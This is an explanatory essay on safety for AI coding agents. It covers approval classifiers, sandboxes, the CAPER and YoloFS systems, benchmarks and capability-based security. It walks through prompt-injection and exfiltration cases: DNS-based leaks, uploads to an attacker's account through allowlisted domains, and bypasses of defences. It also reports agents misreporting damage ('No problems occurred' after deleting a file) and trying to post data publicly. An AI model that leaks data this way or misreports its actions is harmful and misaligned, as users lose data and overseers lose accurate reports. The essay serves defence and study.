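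In auto mode, a classifier judges what the credential is for, so the user isn't asked about every read. An agent that logs in to the project's repository in the usual way can continue, while one that searches the machine for any token that works should be stopped. This approach is closer to what users care about than a ban on reading secrets, and it produces few prompts. However, it requires the classifier to judge how far the user's consent extends, which is what it does worst. For example, "Fix the staging login" plainly permits the agent to use the staging password, but may not permit it to try a second password from the same file when the first one fails.

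## Tests and build scripts that do more than the command shows

To judge whether a command fits the user's request, a classifier has to know what the command does, and the command's text often doesn't show that. Wu and colleagues give an example in *Shall We Approve?*. A user asks an agent to remove the files produced by an earlier build and compile the program again, and the agent proposes "make clean && make". Make is a program that runs the commands listed under named jobs in a file called the Makefile. In one project, the "clean" job deletes the build folder, which the second half of the command recreates. In another project, the same command deletes the source code and Git's internal folder, which holds the project's history.

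Both deletions are local, so a rule based only on location would allow either one. They differ in whether anyone can undo them. If the developer pushed recently, a server still has most of the code, but every commit since then is gone.

Some products check commands against a list of dangerous patterns. But an agent can delete a file with "rm", with "find" or with one line of Python, and the list has to cover every variant. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, and such filters contributed to 52 of them. The agent often doesn't know what happened. One reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, and where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases.

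### Running the tests runs the project's code

Anthropic's sample instructions give running tests as an example of a local, reversible action, and it usually is one. But a test is code that calls part of the program and checks the result, and the command that starts the tests runs everything that code calls. A test of the login page might create an imaginary customer, request a new password for them and check that the program sends the right email. Developers normally replace the email service with a mock, an imitation that records the message without sending it. Integration tests check whether separate parts of a system work together, so they often use a real database or service. If a settings file contains the address of the live email service, the tests may send real email.

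On the evening of 17 June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent part of its mailing list an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1" and the text "This template is used by integration tests only" (Next TV, *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern*, 2021). Some recipients suspected an advertisement for a new show (KSAT, *Yes, it was the intern*, 2021). HBO Max apologised for sending an empty test email by mistake and blamed an intern. The company did not say whether a test run had sent the email or somebody had chosen the wrong template by hand, though the email's wording suggests that the template belonged to an automated test.

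The email did no harm because it was nearly empty. A test email that used the template for cancelled subscriptions would have caused more trouble, and HBO Max couldn't have recalled it either. Reading the test command beforehand wouldn't have helped, because the command can look the same whether the tests use a mock or the live service.

### Why a program can't always tell from the code

A program could read the tests first and try to work out whether they will contact the network. This is easy for some tests, but no program can do it correctly for all of them.

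Suppose a checker N could read any program and always answer correctly whether that program would open a network connection. Take a program Q that only calculates, and write a new program P that runs Q and then opens a connection. P connects only if Q eventually finishes, so:

N(P) = yes ⇔ Q finishes

N would therefore determine, for every such Q, whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, a result called the undecidability of the halting problem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has.

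The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker can still report "possibly" whenever it can't exclude a connection, as static checks of effects do in some programming languages, but it then raises false alarms. Real test suites would probably trigger many, because the code that opens a connection is often in a downloaded library or a compiled program, and the address may be in a settings file.

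### Builds with the network cut off

Blocking a program's network access is much easier than predicting whether it will try to connect. The build tools Nix and Bazel can run builds and tests without a network, mainly so that a build gives the same result on every computer. A build that downloads files may give different results when those files change.

On Linux, Nix by default runs each build in a sandbox with no network access, where the build can see only its declared dependencies, a temporary folder and a few other permitted paths. A package's tests usually run as part of the build, so the same limits apply to them. Nix allows network access for a download if the package's author has declared a checksum of the expected result in advance. The checksum restricts what the download step can bring in but not what it sends out, although the sandbox leaves it little to send.

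A user can lack this protection without having changed any setting. On macOS, Nix's sandbox is off by default. On Linux, Nix by default turns the sandbox off when the operating system doesn't allow it.

Bazel's sandbox lets builds and tests use the network by default. Bazel's *Allow network access by default, unless a target has a "block-network" tag* explains that the developers introduced this default to avoid a performance problem caused by a Linux kernel bug. A project can now block the network with one setting and exempt the tests that need it. VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings*, from the consultancy's handbook on a release candidate of Bazel 10, recommends this setting and confirms that the network is still open without it.

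Bazel's *Sandboxing* explains that on Linux the default sandbox makes everything outside the build's own folder read-only, so a faulty test can't delete the user's home directory. But the test can read files anywhere on the disk, including any that hold credentials, and with the network open it can send them out. If Bazel runs inside a Docker container, as it may when an agent works in one, it normally falls back to a simpler sandbox that doesn't make the rest of the disk read-only.

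Bazel's setting for blocking the network doesn't affect steps that run outside the sandbox, which includes everything on Windows. VirtusLab also warns that Bazel reuses saved results from before the change, so a test that passed last week by using the network still counts as passed. To find out which tests need the network, the developer has to clear the saved results and run everything again.

When an agent runs tests without network access, part of the local rule is guaranteed to hold, because the tests can't email a customer or upload a file, whatever their code contains.

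### Running a command before approving it

CAPER, the system that Wu and colleagues built, runs a command without a network and then decides whether to keep the results. The agent works in a container, and each shell command goes through these steps:

1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there with the network off. A tracing program records which files the command reads and changes, which other programs it starts and which connections it attempts. CAPER holds back the command's output, so the agent doesn't see it yet.
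3. It condenses the record into a short report of file changes, connection attempts, output and reads of protected files such as stored credentials.
4. A language model, the approver, receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It either allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, CAPER keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If not, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

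If s is the state of the container and a is the command, the next state is:

s′ = run(s, a) if the approver allows a, and s′ = s if it blocks a

An allowed command runs only once, because the trial run is also the real one. CAPER holds back the output, so it can keep a printed password from reaching the agent's model. The approver is also a model, so the report gives only the type of each recognised credential, not its value.

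The report has to be short because the raw record is mostly noise, such as a program loading its libraries. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record. The report includes the changed lines for small text files. If a process read a file and later tried to open a connection, the report also lists that file as a possible source of whatever the process would have sent.

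In one test, an agent ran a project script called "check-deps", whose name suggests that it checks dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the file with the project's passwords, printed 165 bytes and repeatedly tried to reach three network addresses. The connections failed because there was no network. The approver blocked the command, reasoning that a dependency check doesn't need the passwords.

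No file had changed, so the diff would have been empty. The approver had reason to be suspicious because the report showed the same command going online and reading a settings file. Either action alone could have been innocent, since a real dependency check may well go online to look for newer versions, and many programs read their settings file when they start.

### Holding file changes for review

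*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* introduces YoloFS, a filesystem that also lets commands run before the user reviews their changes. It saves the agent's changes separately and leaves the user's real files alone. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user accepts or discards the remaining changes, which the agent can't do itself. Unlike Git, YoloFS covers files outside the project and files that the user has told Git to ignore.

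YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a sensitive file, because reading a secret cannot be undone. Suppose an agent builds a program that depends on a malicious library, and the library's build script tries to read the developer's key for logging in to other computers. YoloFS lets the build start, pauses it when the script tries to open the key, and asks the user about that file. The user's answer can apply to all later attempts to open the file, whichever command makes them.

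YoloFS's developers tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes because they looked plausible. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three projects, since YoloFS hadn't yet applied them to the real files.

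The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to notice than in ordinary work. But the results support the idea that an agent can correct many of its own mistakes if it learns what its commands did. YoloFS also reduced interruptions. On 112 simple file tasks, users would have answered 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 in ordinary Claude Code, with almost identical success rates.

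YoloFS covers only files. If the tests email the company's customers, there may be no changed file for anyone to review.

### Results on two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with six other systems on two sets of tasks. The first comes from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which has 716 tasks in which an agent works on a realistic project inside a container. In 289 tasks, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In 186, nothing is malicious, but one obvious way of doing the job is dangerous. In the remaining 241, the request is reasonable, but something in the project, such as a comment or a setting, shows that carrying it out there would do damage. For example, resetting a database is routine during development but disastrous if the database is live.

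A run counts as harmful if the agent's commands or the resulting changes match a list of harmful patterns, or if a language model judges the run harmful. Of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of harm, at 54.7% of the runs in which the agent made a real attempt. Harm was nearly as common without planted instructions (68.3%) as with them (70.1%), and most common when the project contained a warning (82.5%).

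Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks that require only a shell, with a newer model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent. They also corrected the patterns, which had flagged some harmless commands, and counted failed attempts in the total. Their rates are therefore not comparable with the original ones. Without approval, GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of the tasks, and the older DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 52.7%.

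Wu and colleagues built the second set, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 of the YoloFS projects. In each task, the user asks the agent to do an ordinary job by running a particular tool, such as a script that runs the project's tests. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file that the request doesn't mention. The damaging code appears in one of four places: in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without its source code. This gave 102 dangerous tasks. Each has a harmless version with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does only its job. If a system blocks the command in the harmless version, that is a false alarm.

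| System | Harm in SABER tasks | Harm in dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Rule checker and three safety models | 15.0–18.8% | 62.7–94.1% | 2.0–18.6% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
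| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two versions of Claude Code, which both used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for approval. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. Subscribers don't get this combination of models, so the auto mode figures don't update Anthropic's own error rates. They do show how much a classifier misses when it has no information about what a tool does.

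The comparison is less fair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues judged the files before any user had reviewed them, although YoloFS is designed around that review. The version they tested also blocked nothing, so it lacked the prompts that protect secrets. The 35.3% measures how often the agent failed to correct the damage by itself. The agent went back to an earlier state at least once in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 tasks in which it never went back, 33 ended in harm.

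CAPER's advantage comes from observing the effects. Wu and colleagues gave the same approver different information about the YoloFS-Ext tasks:

| What the approver received | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

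The model made its predictions by reading the command and the files the command referred to. This prevented slightly more harm than observation did, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless tools. It blocked every compiled tool, whose code the model couldn't read, and even 46.2% of the simplest scripts. Rice's theorem doesn't explain why it blocked those scripts, because a person could see at a glance what they do. But the experiment illustrates how, in practice, a cautious approver that relies on reading code blocks too many harmless tools, whereas a trial run shows what the tool did at least once.

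CAPER prevented harm, but it also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without any approval to 48.6%. The agent declined or stopped to ask in 19.1% of the tasks with CAPER, compared with 9.1% without any approval. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, though these tasks, like Cordon's, are risky by design. Its approver took about three seconds per command, and the snapshot and tracing added about half a second to each allowed command.

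Every harm in YoloFS-Ext is a local deletion or overwrite, so the results on hidden damage don't cover hidden network calls. A rule that allows any action with "no effect beyond my machine" would have let all 102 harms happen.

SABER has some evidence on outside effects, although its network services are simulated. In tasks where the agent could leak information, harm fell from 27.2% without approval to 4.3% with CAPER. In tasks about outbound connections, it fell from 9.6% to 5.8%, but there were at most 66 such tasks, so the difference is only two or three tasks.

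### What a run without a network can't show

A program may behave differently when it can't connect. The dependency script failed to reach any address, so the report couldn't show what it would have sent. It helped that the script read the passwords before trying to connect. In the opposite order, it might have stopped at the first error, and the report would have contained only a failed connection, which is normal for a dependency check. Some test suites skip their network tests when they are offline. An approver would correctly find such a run harmless, but the same tests could send email the next time they run on a build server with a connection.

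An attacker could exploit this with code that detects the sandbox or delays its damage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER.

For honest code, the more common problem is that some tests need a live service. If the login tests use a shared test database, they fail under CAPER even when the fix is correct, and the agent may waste time on a bug that doesn't exist. For the same reason, a push to a remote server would fail in the configuration Wu and colleagues tested, even if the approver allowed it. The developer can open the network, but then the trial run contacts the real service before the approver has decided. CAPER can restore the container afterwards, but it can't recall an email. Fault-tolerant systems avoid this problem by holding output back.

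Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recording proxy, a program that logs each request and returns a placeholder response. The approver would then see what the tests tried to send without anything reaching the real service. This would have worked well for HBO Max's email, since a test that sends a message usually needs only a confirmation in return. It works less well for the login tests, which need the database to return the right customer.

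They also suggest letting the container reach some real services, such as package registries. They argue that this is compatible with rollback because anything the registry returns stays in the container. Restoring the snapshot removes the downloaded package, but the registry still has whatever the request contained.

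## Data sent out through permitted requests

A web search, like a request to a package registry, can have an outside effect without changing anything. If the agent repairing the login page copies an entire unfamiliar error message into a search, it may send out a customer's email address.

The sender of a web request chooses the address, which can contain almost any text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who runs a website can therefore plant instructions for an agent to request an address on that site with private data in it, and then read the data in the log. The request may happen in the background, when a program loads an image or previews a link, so the user may never notice it.

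A computer can disclose data through a site's name without connecting to the site. To find the site's numeric address, it first sends the name to a name server. This lookup normally travels on to a server that answers for the domain's owner, who can then read the name and any data in it.

Both are outside effects on the direct reading of "local", because something leaves the machine as the agent acts. A product allows them when it checks whether an action changes anything but not where the action sends data. HTTP classifies fetching a page as "safe", and Claude Code's auto mode runs read-only web requests by default.

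### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, where he asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program passed none of it on. The program might be a tax calculator whose owner would like to know the customers' incomes. A miscalculation gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. An agent's user is in much the same position, since the diff shows a bad edit but not a disclosure.

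Lampson listed ways a service can leak data and sorted them into three kinds of channel. The last column of the table shows how they apply to a coding agent.

| Channel | Lampson's examples | For a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: something the service can write and another program can read | A file in the owner's directory; a message to another program; a lock on a shared file | A file in a synced folder |
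| Legitimate: an output the service is supposed to produce | The bill | The address in a web request |
| Covert: an effect that nobody meant to carry information | The load the service puts on the computer | The timing of its requests |

The bill is the closest parallel to a web request. The service's owner must receive a copy, so a dishonest service can encode data in it, for instance in the last digits of the amount. Strict rules on the form of bills can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take far-reaching measures. A website must likewise receive the address to know which page to return. An address can hold much more data than a bill, easily enough for a password.

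Forbidding a program to call any other program would certainly confine it, but Lampson called this rule quite impractical because even ordinary dealings with the operating system can leak data. A confined program can signal by opening and closing a file that another program is trying to use, or by varying how heavily it uses the computer. The second signal is noisy, but as long as the effect on the computer isn't zero, a suitable code can get the data through reliably, if slowly. A confined program can be allowed to call programs that the customer trusts, but then those programs, including the operating system, have to block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system.

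The proposed remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill from published prices, and the service may refuse the job, as with a purchase order. The operating system handles the covert channels by making the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. A less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

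In 1975 Steven Lipner concluded that a system could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but could close the covert ones only at an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Portland State University (2007). Time makes the covert channels hard to close. According to slides from Purdue University, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity, and even then its users would have a sense of time from outside the system. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (1992) describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so fixing bugs doesn't remove them.

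Lipner's easy solution for legitimate channels relied on access control and formal models of confidentiality, which label information by how secret it is and stop it from flowing to less secret places. Some programming languages have types that do something similar. Files on a developer's laptop rarely have such labels. If they did, and the whole project counted as secret, an agent that had read the project could no longer look anything up on the web. The legitimate channel is the main problem for coding agents because it can carry a lot of data and their work depends on it.

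### A list of harmless commands

Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in 2025, listed as CVE-2025-55284. It could run commands from a list deemed safe without asking the user. According to the official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), the list was too broad, so an agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without confirmation. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to get hostile text into the agent's context. The advisory doesn't specify how the data would be sent, but Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who reported the flaw, had used DNS lookups.

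Commands that only query the network presumably seemed harmless because they can't damage anything. The severity score in the advisory likewise lists no impact on the system's integrity or availability, but a high impact on confidentiality. Anthropic fixed the flaw and forced users of old versions to update.

### Rules for a whole session

In an attack like this, the agent reads some text, opens a file and requests an address, all of which are routine steps for an agent. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", therefore considers an agent's capabilities together in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The trifecta consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, because language models follow instructions in whatever they read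 and can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from an attacker's. Outward communication includes any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click.

The risk depends on the whole session rather than on any one tool. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol give the example of an email search tool, whose safety depends on what other tools the agent has. Approving actions one at a time is poorly suited to this risk, because a user who sees a request to fetch a page can't tell from it whether the agent read a stranger's bug report ten minutes earlier.

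Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs to read untrusted content, access private data and communicate externally within one context must be supervised by a person or another reliable check. In Meta's main example, an attacker sends an email assistant a message with instructions to forward the inbox. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by giving it no private data, or by requiring a person to check drafts to anyone other than trusted recipients. An agent's capabilities may also change during a session. For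 example, it could browse the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to internal systems.

Property C sensibly covers both changes and disclosures, since a change can also disclose data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a demonstration against Supabase, a database service. A customer's support ticket contained instructions to copy a private table into the same ticket. The agent only had to add a row to the company's own database, but the customer could read that row. With read-only access to the database, the agent couldn't have disclosed the table this way.

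The combined heading also makes the Rule of Two stricter than the trifecta for an agent that works offline:

| What the agent has in the session | All of the trifecta? | Supervision under the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Private project, a stranger's bug report, web access | Yes | Yes |
| Private project, a stranger's bug report, file editing but no network | No | Yes, if a local edit counts as changing state |
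| Private project, permission to push, text from trusted colleagues only | No | No |
| Web pages by strangers, web access, no private data or sensitive systems | No | No |

Meta doesn't define "state", and its coding example is about changes to production systems. But the stricter reading is sensible, because instructions hidden in the bug report could make an offline agent delete the project or add a security flaw to the login page, which would reach customers with the next push.

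### What the critics say

Willison's own criticism of the trifecta is that it covers only data theft. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he welcomed the Rule of Two for including other damage, but he soon found a gap in it. Meta's diagram had labeled the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state "safe", although an agent with both can do harm without any private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk" and explained that the rule is a minimum protection against the worst results of prompt injection. An agent without property B (access to sensitive systems or private data) can still change things, but only in systems that don't matter much, such as a test environment.

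Other readers objected that the effects of untrusted text can outlast the session. An agent might read hostile web pages while it has no access to private data, then save some notes. In the next session, it has full access to the project and opens the notes, which look like the user's own file. The rule treats a new context as a fresh start, even though the notes are still on disk. These readers preferred to mark data from untrusted sources and everything derived from it, much as Cordon tracks dependencies. This is more precise than counting properties but much harder to build.

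Perhaps the most practical objection is that useful agents tend to need all three properties. A coding agent reads private code, opens documentation written by other people, and makes changes. The rule therefore requires supervision, and if the user is the supervisor, approval fatigue returns. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also excludes agents' own mistakes from the rule's scope, although these can disclose just as much. In the incident Glow reported, agents published screenshots even though nobody had planted instructions for them.

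Willison still prefers a crude limit to a clever filter. The strongest evidence for his view comes from a study in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human attackers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12.

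Auto mode is a more recent defence, and no attack got past it in Trajectory Labs' test. Willison accepted that it was better than constant prompts but wanted independent confirmation. Within weeks, Rehberger reported an attack that worked about 80% of the time (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). The attacks in Trajectory Labs' test had been tuned against an older Claude model, whereas Rehberger was looking for a way past auto mode itself.

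### Why allow read-only requests at all?

An agent without web access can't read the documentation for a library released last month or install a package the project needs. Most addresses that agents request are ones any developer would request, so asking the user to approve each one would only add to approval fatigue.

Some products download packages before the agent starts work. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup script with full internet access installs the packages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the system removes any configured secrets before the agent starts. The agent has no network access by default, so it can't send the project anywhere, but it also can't download another package if it finds partway through that it needs one.

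A system can also let the agent fetch pages but not write their addresses. Before ChatGPT fetches a page automatically, OpenAI checks whether the exact address appears in an index of the public web, built by a crawler with no access to users' conversations. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's data. If the address isn't in the index, the agent looks for another source or the user gets a warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* adds that the user may see the information the request would send.

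This comes close to Lampson's masking, because the agent no longer determines what the address contains. It still chooses which address to request, though, and a choice among n addresses can convey up to

log₂ n bits

so one request out of 1,024 possible ones can reveal ten bits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests keeping copies of fetched pages for a while, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Some leakage would remain, but at a lower rate, which was Lampson's cheaper alternative.

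Permitted requests can still leak personal data. Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude's chat accepted addresses from the user, from search results and from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a hostile site could learn a user's name, home city and employer from which of its links Claude followed. Willison reports that the tool no longer follows links found on fetched pages.

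OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, goes further and limits outgoing requests in general. It doesn't stop hostile text from affecting the answers. It also removes useful functions, so OpenAI's head of security recommends it for people at elevated risk. Willison points out that, by implication, the default settings presumably don't withstand a determined attacker.

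### Approved destinations that accept uploads

An allowlist restricts a program to approved destinations. The argument for it is that an attacker can use a stolen password only if they can read it where it arrives. If an agent includes a password in a web address it requests from a package registry, the registry's operators might find it in their log, but the attacker who planted the instructions to send it wouldn't. The password is still disclosed, but to a less dangerous audience.

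This works for a site that only offers downloads, but many of the sites developers need also accept uploads. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists about 70 domains in a preset allowlist that Codex's cloud version has for downloading and building software. One is GitHub, where anybody can open an account and publish what they like. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's may permit exfiltration, and that the network filter in Claude Code's sandbox checks the destination of traffic but does not otherwise inspect it. Docker, which makes sandboxes for agents, has published the same warning. Yet its "Balanced" policy allows code hosts, and Docker's *Policies* explains that agents can do little without them.

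In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection* describes how instructions hidden in a document made the agent upload the user's file to Anthropic's file service, where the attacker could collect it. Users already trusted Anthropic with their files, but this upload went to the attacker's account, and an allowlist of domains doesn't distinguish between accounts. According to Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was preparing changes.

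An agent that is allowed to download but not upload may still be able to send data out. Codex can limit an agent to HTTP's read-only methods, which rules out the usual way of submitting data. But PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* points out that some approved sites accept submissions through an ordinary page request. The default allowlist for the browser in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, included a service that lets anyone collect and view incoming requests, so an agent could send data to an outsider by fetching a page there.

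An approved server can also pass data on. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the security startup AIR reported in October 2026 that an agent could use an approved server to bypass the network allowlist in Vercel's sandbox, and Vercel had no patch yet.

Even a perfect allowlist covers only the traffic that goes through it. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list applies to shell commands, while the built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, according to Anthropic's current documentation. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different gap. It let the agent send email to the user's own inbox without approval, but when the user opened such a message, images in it could trigger requests that carried data to outside websites.

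A classifier can check who will be able to read the data. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, an agent tried to put it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Auto mode also checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. But it missed 5.7% of the synthetic exfiltration attempts in Anthropic's first tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later wrote several kinds of attacks, including exfiltration. Anthropic used some of them to improve the classifier, which reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

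A credential proxy can apply a narrower rule without a model's judgement. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one in the web version of Claude Code that checks both the credential and the Git operation, for example that the agent is pushing only to the configured branch. The proxy checks for a limited credential made for this purpose, so an attacker's own credential shouldn't work as it did in the Cowork attack. But if the repository is public, a push to the configured branch can still publish a password.

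## Capability systems: what a program can reach and what it can cause

The credential proxy in the web version of Claude Code lets an agent push only to the configured branch. Capability-based security applies the same idea to everything a program can act on. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource, such as a file, and gives the right to use it. A program that knows a file's name but has no capability for it can't open it.

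The term "capability" goes back to Dennis and Van Horn's *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), which describes a design for computers that run many people's programs at once. Each computation has a numbered list of capabilities. An entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, for example read it but not change it. It also records whether the computation owns the object, since an owner may delete it or give others access. A program uses a capability by giving its number in the list, so it has no way to refer to an object that isn't listed.

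Most operating systems instead rely on ambient authority, so a program may do whatever its user may do. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save one file, but runs with all of the user's rights. It could search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any of the system's rules. A coding agent's shell commands also run with all of the user's rights unless a sandbox removes some.

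Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In "cp foo.txt bar.txt", the shell gives cp two file names and cp opens the files itself, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens both files and passes the open files to cat. cat needs no other access, although today's systems also give it the user's other rights. An open file passed in this way works much like a capability.

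### The confused deputy

Ambient authority can cause damage even when every program works as intended. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also kept a file in a system directory, SYSX, with statistics on which language features people used.

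To make the statistics work, the engineers gave the compiler a licence to write files in SYSX, the directory where the compiler itself was stored. The same directory contained the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging information. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging information overwrote the billing records.

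Hardy found no good place to add a check. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name files there. It couldn't refuse every file in SYSX either, since some people had legitimate access to that directory, and a ban on BILL alone would have left other sensitive files unprotected. The engineers added a way for the compiler to choose which of its two sets of rights to use, but some applications soon needed more than two. At one point, the rules for opening a file contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

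The compiler had the customer's rights for the debugging information and the licence for the statistics, but when it opened a file it couldn't specify which to use. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. A customer without access to BILL couldn't supply a capability for it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved that capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

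The two files at Tymshare were in the same directory on the same computer, so a rule based on where an action takes effect could not have distinguished the harmless write from the harmful one.

An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's bug report is also a confused deputy, because it uses the developer's rights for the stranger's purpose. Capabilities would help less here than they did with the compiler, whose code can specify which capability goes with which output. A language model can't reliably tell the developer's requests from the stranger's, so it may use the developer's capability to carry out the stranger's request. Capabilities still limit the damage, because naming a file in the bug report doesn't give the agent access to it.

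### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission (direct rights) from authority (all possible effects) with an example. Suppose Bob has no permission to read a file, but Alice does and sends him copies of the text. Bob then has authority to read the file. This authority depends partly on permissions (Alice may read the file and talk to Bob) and partly on Alice's behaviour. If Alice stopped sending copies, Bob would lose the authority, although nobody's permissions would have changed.

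What counts as a permission depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is the operating system, running Git is a permission and changing a colleague's repository is only a possible consequence. If it is the Git server, changing the repository is the permission, though the effects an agent can cause are the same. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) developed the distinction between permission and authority further but defined both terms informally. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

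An agent's sandbox might block the network but let the agent read the project's settings file, which contains a password, and write notes in a folder that a sync program copies to a server. A colleague's computer reads from that server.

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Settings file, notes | Notes |
| Sync program | Notes | Server |
| Colleague's computer | Server | – |

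All the agent's permissions are on the laptop. To find out where the password could go, we can use the rules in Bishop and Snyder (1979), *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, from which Miller and Shapiro adapted their distinction. Write x ⇢ z if x can learn what z contains or knows, directly or through others. Two of the four rules are enough:

- **Post:** if x may read y, and z may write y, then x ⇢ z.
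- **Spy:** if x can read y, and y can read z, then x ⇢ z.

In the first rule, x and z must be active programs, and in the second, x and y must be. The readings in the second rule can themselves be indirect. The password's route then takes four steps:

1. The agent writes the notes and the sync program reads them, so sync program ⇢ agent.
2. The sync program writes to the server and the colleague's computer reads it, so colleague ⇢ sync program.
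3. By the second rule, colleague ⇢ agent.
4. The agent may read the settings file, so colleague ⇢ settings file.

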